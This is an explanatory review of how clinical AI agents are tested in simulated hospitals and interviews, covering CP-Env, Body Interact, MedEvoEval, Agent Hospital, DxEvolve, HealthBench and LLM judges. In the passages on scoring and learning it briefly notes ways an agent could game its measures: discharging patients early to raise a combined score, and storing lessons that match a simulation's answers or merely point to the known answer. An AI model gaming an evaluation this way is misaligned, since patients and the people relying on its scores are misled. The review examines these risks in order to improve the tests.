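A simulated hospital needs a way to work out what would have happened after a decision that nobody made. This is called the counterfactual problem, and replaying a real patient's record doesn't solve it. Suppose the real doctors prescribed potassium at eight in the morning for the patient with a level of 2.9, and by six in the evening the level was 3.8. An agent that forgets to prescribe anything and repeats the test at six will also find 3.8, because that is the result in the record. So will an agent that orders five times the right dose, although the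 overdose could have stopped the patient's heart.

Missing tests cause similar trouble. Suppose the real doctors found an inflamed gallbladder with an ultrasound, and the agent orders a CT scan. The record contains no CT scan, so the designer has to choose a reply:

| Reply to the agent | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Not available" | Hints that the real doctors saw no need for the scan, and penalises a reasonable choice |
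| A normal result | Could be false, since a CT scan might well have shown the inflammation |
| An invented result | Depends on the judgment of whoever invents it, who usually knows the diagnosis |

SDBench chose the third reply, which is to invent a result. This is a tolerable compromise for a diagnostic puzzle because doctors can judge whether the invented results fit the case. It works less well for treatment. A doctor can say what a CT scan of an inflamed gallbladder would probably show, but would be much less confident about how a particular patient would have responded to a different antibiotic.

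Conversations raise a milder version of the problem, because a record seldom includes the patient's own words. A designer might build a simulated patient from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis. They may record the symptoms that fit it and leave out those that turned out to be irrelevant. The simulated patient could then give a clearer history than the real patient gave on arrival, which would make the agent look better at diagnosis than it is.

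### Simulators that respond to the agent

Some simulators let the agent's decisions change the patient's path through the hospital. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed cases from leading medical journals in a simulated hospital with four stages. The model under test plays each member of staff in turn. As triage nurse, it sends the patient to a department. As the specialist there, it takes a history and orders tests. It then retrieves and interprets the results, and finally makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. If the evidence is inconclusive, it can send the patient back for more tests or call a meeting of simulated specialists.

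The model writes a report after each encounter, and whoever sees the patient next relies on it. An error in one report can therefore affect later encounters, which a single interview would never reveal. For example, if the triage nurse omits a symptom, the specialist may start with a mistaken idea of the patient's condition.

The main results for four of the nine models were:

| Model | Finished the pathway | Chose a suitable department | Correct diagnosis in top three | Overlap with the real patient's tests |
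|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 75.4% | 44.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 73.2% | 39.5% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.0% | 66.9% | 39.7% | 27.3% |

Finishing the pathway is weak evidence that a model diagnosed the patient correctly. Some of the other models got stuck in loops, lost track of the stage they had reached or sent badly formatted requests, but a model can avoid all of these faults and still get the diagnosis wrong more than half the time.

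The last column shows the number of tests that both the model and the real doctors ordered, divided by the number that at least one of them ordered. Zhu and colleagues attribute the very low figures for GPT-5 and Gemini to excessive testing. If they are right, the real patient never had most of the tests GPT-5 ordered, so the counterfactual problem arose constantly and the simulated hospital had to generate the missing results.

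A low overlap isn't necessarily a mistake, since the doctors in the published case may have missed a useful test. But GPT-5 used only 7.0% of the results it ordered, which is harder to defend. In a real hospital, unnecessary tests cost money, take up staff time and sometimes produce false alarms that lead to more tests. CP-Env scores the excess but doesn't simulate these consequences. The illness also comes from a finished case report, so a delay doesn't make the patient sicker.

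Medical schools already use software in which delay affects the simulated patient. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Body Interact, a commercial training program with a three-dimensional virtual patient. The patient's condition changes with time and treatment, and the clock keeps running while the model computes its next action. The model received screenshots, scans and recordings of the patient's lungs, and chose from the same menus that students use. It had 20 minutes per case.

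In one run, a 58-year-old man had fever, cough, chest pain and a blood oxygen level of 89%. The model gave him oxygen through a nasal tube, which raised the level only to about 90%, so it switched to a mask that delivers more. It listened to his lungs, ordered an X-ray and blood tests, diagnosed severe pneumonia and gave antibiotics and fluids. His oxygen rose to 100% and his temperature fell, but his heart was still beating dangerously fast, so the model called a lung specialist. A test based on an old record could not have shown whether the model would notice that the first treatment had barely worked.

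Meincke and colleagues ran each of four cases 60 times and compared the results with 14,691 runs by students. Three were emergency cases (pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure), and the fourth was a diabetic woman at home with low blood sugar.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar: completed the case | 100% | 94.9% |
| Pneumonia: completed the case | 88.3% | 77.8% |
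| Pneumonia: chose the correct diagnosis | 55% | 94% |
| Three emergency cases: completed the case | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Three emergency cases: chose the correct diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Three emergency cases: average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Three emergency cases: recommended dialogue carried out | 22% | 62% |

The pneumonia row makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Gemini often agreed that the man had pneumonia but chose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as the better description of his condition. The dialogue figure is more worrying. Gemini usually stabilised the patient without asking much, and it could succeed this way because talking to the patient was recommended but not required. A more demanding case might include an allergy that the doctor could discover only by asking.

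Part of the model's advantage in speed and completion came from the set-up. The researchers' software pressed buttons for Gemini, while people had to find their way around the screen. Meincke and colleagues recruited an experienced emergency physician as their gold standard, but the physician ran out of time in the heart failure case, which they attribute to the unfamiliar interface and the compressed schedule. Students also ran out of time in 46% of their heart failure runs. The results show that Gemini could manage a changing patient in this software, which is an achievement for a general model without special training, but they are weak evidence that it would treat heart failure better than an emergency physician.

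The repeated runs are worth copying in other tests, because a single demonstration would probably not have shown Gemini failing the pneumonia case, which it did in seven of 60 attempts. Gemini took much the same actions each time but in varying order.

### The Clinical Environment Simulator

Patients in a hospital share beds and scanners, so a decision that helps one patient can harm another. If an agent orders a CT scan for every patient with a headache, someone with a stroke may have to wait for the scanner. Body Interact doesn't simulate this, because the doctor has only one patient and never has to wait for a bed.

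*A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, Nature Medicine, March 2026) proposes testing AI in a simulator with two linked parts. A patient engine would simulate how each illness progresses and responds to the AI's treatment, and a hospital engine would track beds, staff workloads and equipment. The AI would work through a realistic health record system. A slow diagnosis could let a patient deteriorate, and extensive tests for one patient could use up capacity that others need. Testers could also add simultaneous emergencies or system failures to see how the AI handles them.

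The AI's score would reflect both the patients' outcomes and how well the hospital ran. Combining the two requires deciding how much harm to patients is acceptable in exchange for a free bed. With the wrong weights, an AI could improve its score by discharging people too early. Meincke and colleagues avoided this by reporting completion, time, cost and communication separately, which lets readers apply their own priorities. A simulated hospital could do the same, or at least publish both parts of the score.

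Luo and colleagues describe the simulator as a framework and say what it "would" do, but publicity a few months later went further. HLTH's *SNUH and Harvard Launch First Virtual Hospital for Medical AI Validation* (2026) reported in June that researchers at Seoul National University Hospital and Harvard Medical School "have developed" it. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, called it a digital replica of a hospital and said that specialists had designed how the diseases progress, with real health records as a second source.

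Neither report gives a score or names an AI system that has taken the test, and both refer to the Nature Medicine paper as the research behind the announcement. The teams may well have built working software since they wrote the paper. But without results, outsiders can't tell whether the simulator distinguishes good systems from bad ones or how much of a hospital it covers, so for now it is best treated as a promising design.

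### Validating a simulated disease

NDTV's report compares the simulator with flight simulators. Engineers can calculate how an aircraft will respond to its controls and check the result against a real flight. Doctors have no comparable equations for most diseases, and they can't give the same patient two different treatments from the same starting point to see which works better.

Developers could instead train a model on millions of health records and let it learn how illnesses progress. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) review such attempts in *Medical world models in healthcare* and warn that modern generative models make it easier to produce courses of illness that look plausible but are not clinically valid. A doctor might find every number in a simulated patient's chart believable and still not know whether the drug would have worked.

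It is easier to check whether a model can forecast disease than whether it can predict the effects of treatment decisions. Fan and colleagues describe Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health histories of 400,000 people in the UK to predict rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Researchers validated it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without adjusting it. That is strong evidence that the model learned something general about how diseases follow one another, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what would change if a doctor chose a different treatment.

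Predicting the effect of a treatment is harder because doctors don't give treatments at random. Patients in intensive care who receive drugs to raise their blood pressure die more often than patients who don't, largely because they were sicker to begin with. A model trained only on the records could wrongly predict that the drugs increase the risk of death. An AI tested in a simulator built on that model would score better by withholding them.

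Fan and colleagues argue that the evidence a model needs depends on what it is claimed to do. A model that forecasts an illness needs accurate forecasts on new patients. A model that compares treatments also needs sound reasoning about cause and effect, a precise description of each treatment and an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. To support real decisions, it would need prospective studies at several hospitals. They found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, which is a learned model of how the state of a patient or environment changes. Most work in the field relies on past data, covers a single task or has not reached clinical use.

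The best precedent for a trusted disease model is UVA/Padova, a simulator of type 1 diabetes built by the universities of Virginia and Padua. It is much narrower than a simulated hospital, using equations to describe how food and insulin change blood glucose in a population of virtual patients. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in testing algorithms that control insulin delivery. Developers could then go straight from the simulator to studies in people, which were still required.

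Diabetes was unusually suitable for simulation because its main outcome is a single number that a sensor can measure every few minutes, and the main influences on that number, insulin and food, are easy to record. Researchers can also measure how volunteers respond to a meal and fit the equations to the results. None of this is true of an elderly patient with pneumonia, heart failure and kidney disease. A hospital simulator would need models of many such patients, and each model could be wrong in a different way.

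Designers could validate a simulated hospital one disease and one use at a time. They would need a completed randomised trial that was not used to build the simulator. They could then give both of the trial's treatments to virtual patients like those who enrolled, and check whether the simulator reproduces the difference in outcomes between the two groups. If it did so for several pneumonia treatments, it would be reasonable to use it to test an AI's choice among them, but not to test how the AI treats strokes.

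Less accurate simulators can still expose decisions that would be wrong under any sensible model of the disease. A simulator doesn't need to predict a patient's exact potassium level to show that an agent ordered five times the right dose, or gave penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy. But when two agents choose different, defensible treatments, their ranking depends on how accurately the simulator models each treatment's effects. Testers should report such a ranking only for diseases where someone has checked the model against real outcomes.

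## How can a test show that a clinical AI learns from experience?

An agent can also train in a simulated hospital. It can treat thousands of simulated patients, find out after each one whether it was right, and use what it learned on the next. But its score may rise only because it memorised its cases or because the later patients were easier.

### Changing the model or keeping notes

One way to make an AI learn is to change its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes one such system, DoctorAgent-RL, in which a doctor model questions a simulated patient and an evaluator scores the consultation. Training then adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of questions that scored well. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and let the agent write notes, which software stores and retrieves when a similar patient arrives.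 The main experiments so far use notes.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares the risks of training a model on new lessons with those of storing the lessons as notes. New training can damage a model's older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and it is hard to locate or remove one lesson once it is spread across the weights. Staff can read, correct or delete a note, but an agent may fail to find a useful old note if newer ones rank above it in the search results. As the collection grows, it also contains more notes that are out of date or contradict each other.

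A claim that a clinical AI learns from experience has four parts, and each needs its own comparison:

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Improvement | The same agent on the same new cases, with and without its accumulated experience |
| Transfer | The same two versions on held-out cases, ideally from another hospital or with other diseases |
| Retention | Results on old cases before and after the agent learns from newer ones |
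| Revision | Results on cases where the right answer has changed since the agent learned it |

### How MedEvoEval works

*MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) attempts all four comparisons, using 700 cases from the Chinese part of MedQA. Software splits each case into three views. In a made-up sample case, a 46-year-old woman has had chest discomfort for two days. The patient's view adds that exertion makes it worse and that heart disease runs in her family. The examination view contains her heart tracing and a slightly raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The manager's view contains the diagnosis, acute coronary syndrome, and the evidence and treatment plan that a good answer should include.

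The agent starts with only a brief complaint. It has four permitted actions:

- ask the patient a question
- request a test from a fixed list
- call a consultant, which is another language model (Zhang switched this off in the memory experiments)
- finish, by giving a diagnosis, the evidence for it, a treatment plan and follow-up.

The clinical AI can take up to ten actions and order up to three tests. A language model acting as manager then marks the answer against the manager's view. If memory is on, the manager also writes short cards for future use. Each card records something that worked, a mistake to avoid, or a rule, such as asking about cardiac risk and prioritizing a heart tracing and troponin when exertion worsens chest discomfort. Before each later decision, a search based on shared words retrieves the three most relevant rule cards.

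The manager gives the diagnosis, evidence and plan a score from 0 to 1 each, and software combines them into an outcome score, S:

S = 0.5 × diagnosis + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × plan

A second score, utility (U), subtracts the cost of getting there:

U = 0.6 × S − 0.2 × (turns ÷ 10) − 0.1 × (tests ÷ 3) − 0.1 × (invalid-test rate)

A turn is a question, a test request or a failed attempt at an action. The invalid-test rate is the share of requested tests that returned no result.

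Suppose an agent gets the diagnosis right (1.0), cites four of the five key pieces of evidence (0.8) and gives half of the expected plan (0.5). It used six turns to ask four questions and order two tests, both of which returned results. Its outcome score is 0.50 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.84, and its utility is 0.504 − 0.120 − 0.067, or about 0.32. One more question would have lowered its utility by 0.02, and a completely wrong diagnosis by 0.30.

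### Practice on the same cases

Zhang had the agent work through 500 of the cases in order and held out 200. The agent ran on Qwen-Turbo, the weakest of four models Zhang had compared. It went through the 500 cases once without memory and then three times with it, keeping its cards from one pass to the next.

| Pass through the 500 cases | Outcome (S) | Utility (U) | Exact diagnosis | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
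| No memory | 0.246 | −0.040 | 9.2% | 6.13 |
| Memory, first pass | 0.261 | −0.029 | 13.6% | 6.32 |
| Memory, second pass | 0.377 | 0.050 | 27.6% | 5.70 |
| Memory, third pass | 0.430 | 0.089 | 34.2% | 5.38 |

Exact diagnoses nearly quadrupled, but most of the increase came when the agent saw the same patients again, with cards that the manager had written after seeing the answers.

The first pass is a better test of learning because most of the cases were new to the agent. On that pass, memory added only 0.015 to the outcome score. If the agent had been learning steadily, its lead over the version without memory should have widened as the cards accumulated. The lead grew very little, from 0.008 on the first 100 cases to 0.021 on the last 100.

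A trend also means little without a comparison. In the same figures, the agent without memory scored 0.318 on the first 100 cases and 0.231 on the last 100, although it could not have learned or forgotten anything in between, so the later cases must have been harder for it. *OpenHospital* (2026) reports that its simulated physicians raised their diagnostic accuracy from 48.11% to 57.34% over 22 batches of training. That may well be learning, but a shift in case difficulty could produce a change of similar size.

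### The 200 held-out cases

Zhang then ran the agent on the held-out cases without memory and again with the cards from all three passes.

| Measure | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (S) | 0.335 | 0.385 | +0.049 |
| Utility (U) | 0.019 | 0.068 | +0.048 |
| Turns | 6.645 | 5.730 | −0.915 |
| Tests | 1.305 | 1.355 | +0.050 |
| Exact diagnosis | 26.0% | 29.5% | +3.5 points |
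| Passed (S of at least 0.7) | 18.0% | 25.5% | +7.5 points |
| Diagnosis not dangerous | 56.5% | 63.5% | +7.0 points |

Zhang used a stricter threshold for significance because, with seven measures, one could easily appear significant by chance. Only the changes in turns and utility met that threshold.

The 0.048 gain in utility partly counts the saved turns again. Saving 0.915 turns adds 0.2 × 0.0915, or about 0.018, which is more than a third of the gain. Most of the rest, about 0.03, comes from the better outcome score, which was not a significant improvement by itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that memory made the agent quicker, but weak evidence that it improved diagnosis. All the clinical measures did improve, so a larger set of cases might confirm a real benefit.

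The manager also added new cards to memory after each held-out case, and the agent could use them on the next one. The gain therefore combines what the agent learned from the stream with what it learned during the held-out run. To measure transfer alone, a tester should freeze the memory before the held-out run.

Zhang did freeze it in a smaller experiment with 100 cases, which compared relevant cards, cards from unrelated cases and no cards. The outcome score was 0.393 with relevant cards and 0.330 with unrelated ones, but the only significant difference between the two was that relevant cards led to more tests. Relevant cards did not differ significantly from no cards on any of nine measures. The gap in outcome score between relevant and unrelated cards was about as large as the gain in the main experiment, so 100 cases may have been too few to detect an effect.

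Feedback quality is a bigger obstacle to applying these results in a hospital. The manager knows the correct diagnosis for every patient and corrects the agent immediately. A real clinic may not learn the diagnosis for weeks, or at all if the patient gets better or goes elsewhere. MedEvoEval measures how well an agent uses perfect feedback, and an agent that does this well could still learn badly from the partial and sometimes mistaken feedback of ordinary practice.

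The weights in the utility formula are also a choice, but Zhang tried 66 ways of weighting diagnosis, evidence and plan, and memory came out ahead on average in all of them. The conclusion depends more on the penalty for each question. Without that penalty, the utility gain would shrink to about 0.03 and would come almost entirely from the uncertain outcome score. There is a good case for removing it, since the dermatologists who read CRAFT-MD's interviews found that GPT-4 often stopped asking questions too soon.

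### Forgetting and revising

To measure retention, Zhang divided a stream of cases into ten stages of 50 and used a standard measure called backward transfer. This is the agent's score on a stage at the end of the stream minus its score on that stage just after learning from it, averaged over the first nine stages. The result is negative if the agent has forgotten things.

The result was −0.0087 for the outcome score and −0.0099 for utility. Both are close to zero, and chance could easily explain them. This is mildly reassuring, although the data are also compatible with an average loss of about 0.03 in the outcome score. Because the software never deletes a card, the experiment tested only whether new cards crowd out old ones. It did not test forgetting in a model whose weights change.

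For revision, Zhang changed the kind of case partway through a stream, altering the combinations of symptoms, the tests needed or the wording:

| Outcome score (S) | Before the change | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.238 | 0.345 | 0.242 |
| With memory | 0.230 | 0.348 | 0.277 |

The agent did much better during the change both with and without memory, so the altered cases must have been easier. It improved by 0.118 with memory and 0.108 without it, a difference too small to show that the agent adapted.

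A change in the mix of cases also differs from a change in medicine. To test revision properly, a tester would have to introduce new guidance that makes some of the agent's notes wrong. For example, an agent could learn from breast cancer cases treated when anthracyclines were standard, and then receive the newer guidance. The tester would count how many patients the agent treated the old way before it changed, and check that it still gave anthracyclines to patients who should have them.

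Few developers seem to have prepared for drift. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of medical agents and found no means of detecting and correcting it in about 98% of them.

### How much do the notes themselves add?

Developers often introduce memory along with other improvements, which makes it easy to overestimate how much experience helped. AgentClinic's notebook experiment is an example. When the doctor model gets a diagnosis right, it writes a short lesson about how it did so, and software retrieves the most relevant lessons for later patients. With the notebook, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 41.1%, a relative gain of 92%.

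But Schmidgall and colleagues report that Llama 3 also reached 41.1% with a different tool, which prompted it to reflect on its reasoning. The notebook might therefore have helped by prompting a weak model to think more carefully. One of the notebook's lessons was that the "timing and onset of symptoms can provide valuable diagnostic insights", which medical students already know before they see patients. A useful control would be to give the model a fixed page of such advice, written before it had seen any cases.

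Other models responded differently. Among the tools, the notebook gave GPT-4o its highest accuracy, 43.0%, while GPT-3.5 lost accuracy with every tool. Claude 3.5 also did best with the notebook, at 56.1%, but it had scored 62.1% without a tool in the main comparison. A memory system that helps one model can evidently harm another, so developers need to repeat the test when they change the underlying model.

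Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal (2025), in *MedAgentSim*, separated the effect of memory from the effects of other additions. Their agent saves the full conversation when its diagnosis is correct. When it is wrong, the agent reflects on the mistake and tries again, and it saves the resulting insight only if the second diagnosis is correct. On 106 MedQA cases, the complete system raised Llama 3.3 from 54.7% to 70.8%:

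| Addition, in order | Accuracy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 54.7% | |
| Measurement component | 59.4% | 4.7 points |
| Memory | 65.1% | 5.7 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.9% | 3.8 points |
| Vote among several doctor models | 70.8% | 1.9 points |

Memory accounts for about a third of the total gain, or six more correct diagnoses. Mistral gained 4.7 points from memory, or five diagnoses. These benefits are plausible but too small to establish with 106 cases. On cases from hospital records, the complete system raised Llama 3.3's score much more, from 36.8% to 79.5%, but the breakdown covers only the MedQA cases, so it doesn't show how much of that gain came from memory.

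### Agent Hospital and its simulated patients

The best-known claim that an AI learned in a simulated hospital comes from *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its doctor agent, running on GPT-3.5, treated 10,000 simulated patients across eight respiratory diseases, which the researchers say could take a human doctor more than two years. The agent saved its correct answers and wrote lessons from its mistakes. Its accuracy on 500 new simulated patients started below 40% on all three tasks. At its best, it chose a suitable examination for 88% of patients, the right disease for 95.6% and the right level of treatment for 77.6%.

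Those 500 patients were new to the agent, but they were generated by the same process as the patients it had learned from. A language model wrote every patient's record from textbook descriptions of the eight diseases. An agent that sees thousands of these records can learn how the model tends to describe influenza, which would help it with the next simulated patient but not with a real one. The tasks were also multiple-choice, with eight possible diseases and three levels of treatment.

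Li and colleagues gave the agent MedQA questions on respiratory disease to show that its learning carried over, and it scored 93.06%. This is a weak test of transfer to patients because MedQA is a static exam. The agent had also studied questions made from a medical reference work and medical news, so treating patients may have contributed little to its score.

### Learning from real hospital records

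DxEvolve provides the best evidence of the group. In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of 2,400 real patients with acute abdominal pain at a Boston hospital. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The DxEvolve agent requests examinations and tests one at a time, then makes a diagnosis. After each practice case, it writes a note on the pattern of illness, which tests to order and how to interpret them.

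Ren and colleagues set aside 400 patients and tested the agent on them as it accumulated notes from the other 2,000. Accuracy rose by about 9 points over the first 1,000 practice cases and by only 0.9 over the next 1,000. The test patients stayed the same, so the rise can't be due to easier cases. The smaller second gain suggests that the first 1,000 patients gave the agent most of what it could learn from notes about four diseases. More capable models kept improving for longer.

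The researchers then took the notes to a hospital in China and tested the agent on 293 patients, some with diseases that had never appeared in its practice cases. They compared it with an earlier diagnostic system and with a version of DxEvolve that had no notes:

| Test patients | Gain over the earlier system | Gain over DxEvolve without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 11.2 points | 9.1 points |
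| China, familiar diseases, translated records | 10.2 points | 5.0 points |
| China, familiar diseases, original Chinese records | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| China, unfamiliar diseases | 17.1 points | 4.5 points |

The last column shows what experience added. Most of the 17.1-point gain on unfamiliar diseases came from DxEvolve's better way of working through a case. The notes contributed 4.5 points, about half of what they contributed in Boston. That is still encouraging, since notes about appendicitis would not obviously help with the two unfamiliar diseases, liver abscess and urinary infection.

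DxEvolve learned from diagnoses in hospital records, which are closer to the feedback a working hospital could provide than an exam's answer key is. However, all its practice cases came from a curated set in which every patient had one of four known diseases. A real emergency department also sees patients whose pain is never explained, and an agent would have to determine what, if anything, to learn from them.

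Ren and colleagues also found that notes from failed cases appeared more often than usual among the notes that helped correct an error. They take this as a sign that the AI learns more from mistakes than from successes. Zhang's results don't support that as a general rule. On 100 cases, cards from failures alone gave an outcome score of 0.267, against 0.263 for cards from both successes and failures.

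### Wrong lessons and private details

An agent that learns from its own cases can also learn something false and apply it to every similar patient. *Agent Hospital* appears to include an example. A simulated patient has had a dry cough, dry mouth and throat discomfort for two weeks. The agent has stored a lesson that a blood test pointing to bacterial infection fits chronic bronchitis better than a common cold, so it diagnoses chronic bronchitis, and the simulation marks this correct. Doctors normally reserve that diagnosis for a cough with phlegm that lasts at least three months a year, two years running. Because the agent learned to match the simulation's answers, its measured accuracy would have risen despite the error.

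Li and colleagues checked each lesson before saving it. The agent retried the failed case with the new lesson and kept the lesson only if it now got the right answer. But the agent had seen that answer when it wrote the lesson, so a lesson could pass just by pointing to it. A stricter check would try each lesson on several other patients, including some with similar symptoms but a different disease.

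Notes at least allow people to intervene. DxEvolve records whether the case behind each note ended in a correct diagnosis, and staff can inspect or withdraw a note. Two clinicians rated 40 of the notes without knowing when the agent had written them, giving later notes an average of 4.47 out of 5 and early ones 4.17. Reading everything would be harder, since Zhang's agent had accumulated 4,500 records after three passes through 500 cases. A tester could measure the danger of false notes directly by planting a few plausible ones, counting how many patients the agent then misdiagnosed, and checking whether deleting the notes restored its earlier performance.

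Remembering past patients also creates a privacy problem. MedAgentSim's memory draws on whole conversations, medical images and laboratory results, and the agent retrieves past conversations while diagnosing someone else. This is harmless with simulated patients, but in a real clinic one patient's history could end up in the advice given to another. Short general rules reveal less than full conversations, but a rule based on a rare disease and an unusual job might still identify someone. Removing every link between a note and its patient would protect privacy better, but staff would struggle to trace a bad note to its source or to delete what the AI had learned from a patient who withdrew consent.

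Testers can check for leaks by giving a simulated patient a distinctive invented detail, such as an unusual surname, and then searching the agent's notes and later consultations for it. The check is less conclusive for a model whose weights have changed, because the model might reveal the detail only in response to a question the testers didn't ask.

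## Who grades the conversations, and how repeatable are the scores?

Tests that simulate thousands of consultations produce more text than doctors can mark. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* puts the output of four models on just 40 vignettes at 1,600 to 2,000 pages. Most designers therefore use an LLM judge to mark the conversations. The score depends partly on the judge, and it may change when someone runs the same test again.

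### Answer keys and rubrics

The simplest way to score a consultation is to compare its outcome with a known answer, as AgentClinic's moderator does with the diagnosis. *ClinEnv* (2026) extends this to treatment, using fixed rules to compare a model's decisions during a hospital stay with those in the patient's record. But the recorded decisions may not have been the only reasonable ones. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) allows for this by giving points for required items, ignoring acceptable ones and deducting points for unexpected ones.

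A rubric can also give credit for how the model reached its answer. Physicians list what a good doctor would do in the case, often with a weight for each item, and a marker decides which items the model completed. An LLM judge can apply a rubric or an answer key, as MedEvoEval's manager does.

Suppose a model interviews the woman whose headaches come from an old boiler. It learns that she feels better at work, orders the right blood test and diagnoses carbon monoxide poisoning. It then tells her to rest at home until an engineer can come. An invented rubric might score the conversation like this:

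| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she feels better away from home | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks whether anyone else at home is ill | +5 | No | 0 |
| Orders a blood test for carbon monoxide | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Diagnoses carbon monoxide poisoning | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Tells her to stay out of the house until it is safe | +10 | No | 0 |
| Explains the problem in plain words | +2 | Yes | 2 |
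| Says an oxygen reading of 98% rules out poisoning | −8 | No | 0 |
| Advises her to rest at home | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The positive items add up to 36 points and the model earned 13, so it scores 36%. A test that checked only the diagnosis would give it 100%, and one that counted the positive items without weights would give it 67%. The weighted score is the most useful here because the advice could kill her. But it depends on the weights the physicians chose and on the judge scoring the important items correctly. If the judge missed the advice to rest at home, the score would rise to 58%.

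Rubrics vary in form. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), for example, each case has 20 criteria worth one point each, with half a point for partial success.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, with weights from −10 to +10, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). A group of 262 physicians contributed to the benchmark. The judge sees a conversation, the model's reply and a criterion, but not the criterion's weight.

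HealthBench doesn't test interviewing, because each conversation is already written and the model supplies only the next reply. A criterion can reward the model for asking about a missing fact, but the model never gets an answer that it has to use.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' judgments that OpenAI used to check its judge. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them that often. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria and would give such a judge only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as the judge. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

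HealthBench scores are hard to compare across studies. The score is 60% in the review of 39 benchmarks and 97.0% for GPT-5 in the NYU team's preprint. The choice of questions and the scoring probably explain more of this gap than differences between the models do.

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional also grades a reply to a fixed conversation. Its designers chose the 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, about one in 29. This gave them a lot of control over the difficulty, so its scores aren't comparable with those on the original HealthBench.

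### Two tests that score whole interviews

In MedPI and MedSP1000, the model conducts the interview itself. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 7,097 conversations between nine models and 366 synthetic patients in 34 clinical scenarios. Judge models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family scored each conversation on up to 105 dimensions, from medication safety to turn pacing. For each group of dimensions, the judge first wrote an imaginary panel discussion of the conversation, then scored each dimension from 1 to 4.

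GPT-5 scored 60–70% on core medical competence and patient safety, which Fajardo and colleagues consider well below what safe use would require. But they rescaled the scores so that 1 became 0% and 4 became 100%. They describe a 3 as competent, yet a model that scored 3 on everything would get only 67%. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 is unsafe, though its low scores on particular dimensions could still point to real faults.

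MedSP1000 uses peer-reviewed teaching cases that medical schools wrote for patient actors. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, turned them into 1,638 simulations with 24,602 rubric items, about 15 per case. One model plays the patient and another supplies test results and moves the case forward. A judge then reads the whole transcript and marks each item as done or not done. The main results were:

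| Model | Rubric items completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 58.7–62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 55.7–59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6% | 54.9–58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 53.0–56.6% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 40.0% | 38.5–41.6% |
| MedGemma (medical) | 39.5% | 37.7–41.1% |

Medical educators wrote the items to assess students, but every item counts equally, which can hide a dangerous mistake. In one stroke case, GPT-5.5 gave twice the recommended first dose of a blood pressure drug and lost only one mark for it.

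Some of the models also had more than one role. Software running on GPT-5.5 prepared the cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played both the patient and the hospital environment. Liang and colleagues had twelve clinicians review 100 cases and 100 finished simulations, and 97.7% of the ratings for the simulations were 4 or 5 out of 5. This is good evidence that the simulations ran properly, but weaker evidence that the judge's verdicts were right, because rating verdicts is less demanding than marking the same transcripts without seeing the verdicts.

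### Can a judge give 105 separate scores?

A score for turn pacing is useful only if the judge can distinguish turn pacing from the general quality of the conversation. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* tested this ability by having three LLM judges and a group of experts rate 80 summaries on four qualities. The judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with the experts' ratings of the same quality and at 0.85 with their ratings of the other qualities, so the four scores contained little more information than a single overall mark. Part of the overlap may be real, since a well-written summary is often good in several ways, and the qualities of a consultation may be easier to separate. But MedPI's judges have to make many more distinctions than the judges in this test.

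Judges can also agree with physicians on some criteria and not on others, which an average over all the criteria would hide. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. In *MedRealMM* (2026), GPT-5's agreement with physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.920 for criteria that describe faults and 0.768 for those that describe good behaviour.

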